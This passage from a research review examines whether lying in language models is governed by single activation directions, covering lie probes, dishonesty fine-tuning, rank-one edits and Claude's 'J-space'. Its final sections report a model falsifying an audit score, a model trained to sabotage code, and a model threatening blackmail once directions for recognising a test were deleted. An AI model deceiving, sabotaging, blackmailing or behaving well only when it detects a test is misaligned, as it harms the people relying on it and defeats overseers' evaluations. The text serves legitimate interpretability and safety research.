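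Using several layers isn't always necessary. The highest score in the table comes from a single layer in Mistral-7B. Herbster and colleagues reached 81.2% with one layer of a much larger model, although that model started from a higher score.

### Detecting a lie without being able to cause one

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a direction that distinguishes lies from honest answers but doesn't control whether the model lies. The causal test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. To get lies, Nyoma told the model to stay in character in a story where the true answer was wrong. The direction was the average activation on these lies minus the average on honest answers to the same questions.

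With the direction added, the model never gave the right answer on eight facts, but most of its outputs were not lies. It answered "Harmony" when asked about Mercury and "Snowfall" when asked about Everest. Adding less of the direction made the model say that it wasn't sure. When Nyoma required a specific, plausible false answer, the model gave one in 0 of 8 cases at every layer and strength. Subtracting the direction from a lying model restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases.

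*Rift* describes the direction as readable but not writable, and contrasts these failures with a detection score of 0.93 (chance is 0.5). That score comes from a separate classifier, not from the vector that failed to steer. Nyoma trained the classifier on each activation's similarity to 48 fixed prompts, so that models of different sizes could share one format. The 0.93 is the average score when a classifier trained on one model family detected lies in another.

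That vector may mostly represent fiction. The lies came from a story-game prompt and the honest answers from plain questions, so their difference includes everything that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. This would explain the storybook outputs. A direction from a bluffing game did no better, but it may have the same problem, since bluffing is also a game with its own prompt.

Restoring the truth is less demanding than producing a convincing lie, because the model only needs to output information it already has, while a convincing lie requires a specific false answer. The failure to restore the truth therefore conflicts more directly with the results of Herbster and colleagues. Even so, eight failures in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, at the 95% confidence level. Nyoma also had modest success steering a GPT-2 small model trained to answer falsely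 when given a trigger. Steering toward honesty raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five base models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers to create dishonest behavior. Probes separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly, and in four of the models they did so within the first three layers. She then added the difference between the copies' average activations to the honest copy's activations and counted wrong answers on 60 questions.

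The results can't show whether the direction controls the answers. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward dishonesty raised its rate of wrong answers from 53% to 80%, but steering it equally hard the opposite way raised the rate to 78%. Many of the steered outputs that Zolfaghari inspected were single words or short strings repeated dozens of times. In the other models, the rates changed less and followed no consistent pattern.

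The size of the push and the layer where it was applied probably caused much of this. Zolfaghari steered at the layer where probes worked best, which in Llama was layer 1, and scaled the push to the average length of an activation there, about 31. The average activations of the two copies differ at that layer by only about 0.05, so the smallest push was some 600 times that difference. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer and found that the earliest and latest ones responded poorly.

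The direction also may not represent dishonesty. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, its score fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. In a control experiment, she fine-tuned two copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could also tell those apart almost perfectly. The direction that separates them differs from the honesty direction, but the result shows how easily a probe can separate two fine-tuned models. The honesty experiment also doesn't test misreporting, since Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the dishonest copies still know the right answers.

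The study also measured the effective rank of the activations, which fell to about 1.06 in some layers of Llama and Qwen but stayed above 60 in the Gemma models. Zolfaghari takes this to mean that some models compress the difference between honest and dishonest answers into nearly one direction while others spread it out. But she computed the rank from all the variation in the activations, including differences between questions. A low value therefore shows that one direction accounts for most of the variation, and that direction may have nothing to do with honesty.

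### What a single direction implies for weight edits

Emergent misalignment is a better example of two-way control. Soligo and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Herbster and colleagues, found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop similar linear representations of misalignment, and that one direction could both induce and remove the misbehavior. Refusal directions can likewise induce and remove refusal. Training added both behaviors to the models, but as discussed earlier, it may not have added honest answering.

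If adding one vector changes a behavior, a rank-one weight edit can often do the same. Suppose steering adds $c\,u$ to the residual stream, and a nearby matrix writes $Wh$ to it. Changing the weights gives

$$(W + uv^\top)h = Wh + (v^\top h)\,u.$$

The edit matches the steering wherever $v^\top h$ is close to $c$. For example, if the first coordinate of $h$ is always about 2, a $v$ with $c/2$ in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere works. Training can also produce a $v$ that makes $v^\top h$ large on some inputs and near zero on others, which a constant steering vector cannot do.

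When rank-one fine-tuning changes a model's behavior broadly, a signal written along one direction at one place in the model is enough to trigger the change. The behavior may still have several dimensions, because later layers can respond to that signal in many different ways.

Small trained edits don't always outperform steering, though. Góral and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters, which restrict the change in each weight matrix to a small rank, toward the same honest and dishonest targets. Honesty on MASK rose from 20.8 to 28.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0 to 29.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 38.0 and 33.9 for steering over many layers.

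### A narrow channel with many directions

The bottleneck reply assumes that information in a model reaches its answer through a limited channel. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, found such a channel, but it involves many directions.

To find it, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

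$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one vector per vocabulary token. An activation with a large component along the "spider" vector makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider", now or later.

The J-space consists of all combinations of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. It accounts for no more than 10% of activation variance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts its capacity at a few dozen concepts at a time.

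A model that can hold only a few concepts at once may still use many dimensions to represent them. Suppose a model has three words with perpendicular vectors and can hold only one word at a time. An edit that blocks all three words must still delete three dimensions. Claude's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the word vectors may span the whole stream, in which case deleting a few fixed directions would leave most of those dimensions intact. To suppress the J-space, the researchers deleted the ten most active word vectors at each token, so the deleted directions changed with the text.

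Their experiments on verbal report show that Claude's answers depend heavily on this small part of the activation. They asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. Across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

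The researchers also used a separate method to build a vector for each concept, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part had only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part, rescaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%, and that effect vanished when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

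Each swap is itself a rank-one edit. Let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be the coordinates of the activation along the word vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$. Exchanging them gives

$$h' = h - (c_s - c_t)(v_s - v_t).$$

The edit computes one number, $c_s - c_t$, and uses it to scale one fixed vector. If the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the edit is the reflection described in the discussion of bottlenecks. For example, an activation with coordinates $(3, 0, 5)$, where the first two stand for "Soccer" and "Rugby", becomes $(0, 3, 5)$.

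A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the capital, language and continent that Claude gave. Swaps of this type fully succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

A swap can also change the report while the model continues to use the original information. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude said French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked and could tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages. This directly supports one part of the bottleneck reply, the claim that a small edit can falsify a report without erasing the knowledge behind it.

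But this edit falsifies reports about only one pair of languages. Falsifying other answers would require other directions, as it would at the model's last step. Making the model lie in general would require a smaller control earlier in the model that determines whether the true answer or a false one enters the channel.

Some factual answers may not use the channel. When researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, while its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. But this experiment is weak evidence about reporting, because the researchers deliberately didn't suppress the words Claude was most likely to say next.

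### Deleting the words for honesty

The J-space also contains words that look like signs of concealment. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during a pre-release audit, "manipulation" became active as it typed the false values. In a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" became active at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. These observations don't show that the words cause the deception.

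Two other experiments deleted words from a model's J-space. One used a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally never does so, but its J-space contains "fake" and "fictional" during the scenario. When the researchers deleted the directions for these and related words, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. Removing a few directions can therefore change whether a model behaves well, even if none of them represents good behavior.

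The other experiment comes closest to the deletion test missing from the steering studies. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even without interruptions, and representations of "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" became active in its J-space. Deleting those representations largely reversed the improvement.

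So a small set of directions can support honest conduct that training has added. But the behavior studied was ethical conduct in general, and the deletion removed several words at once. The deletion also mostly returned the model to how it behaved before that training, which is different from making an honest model lie.
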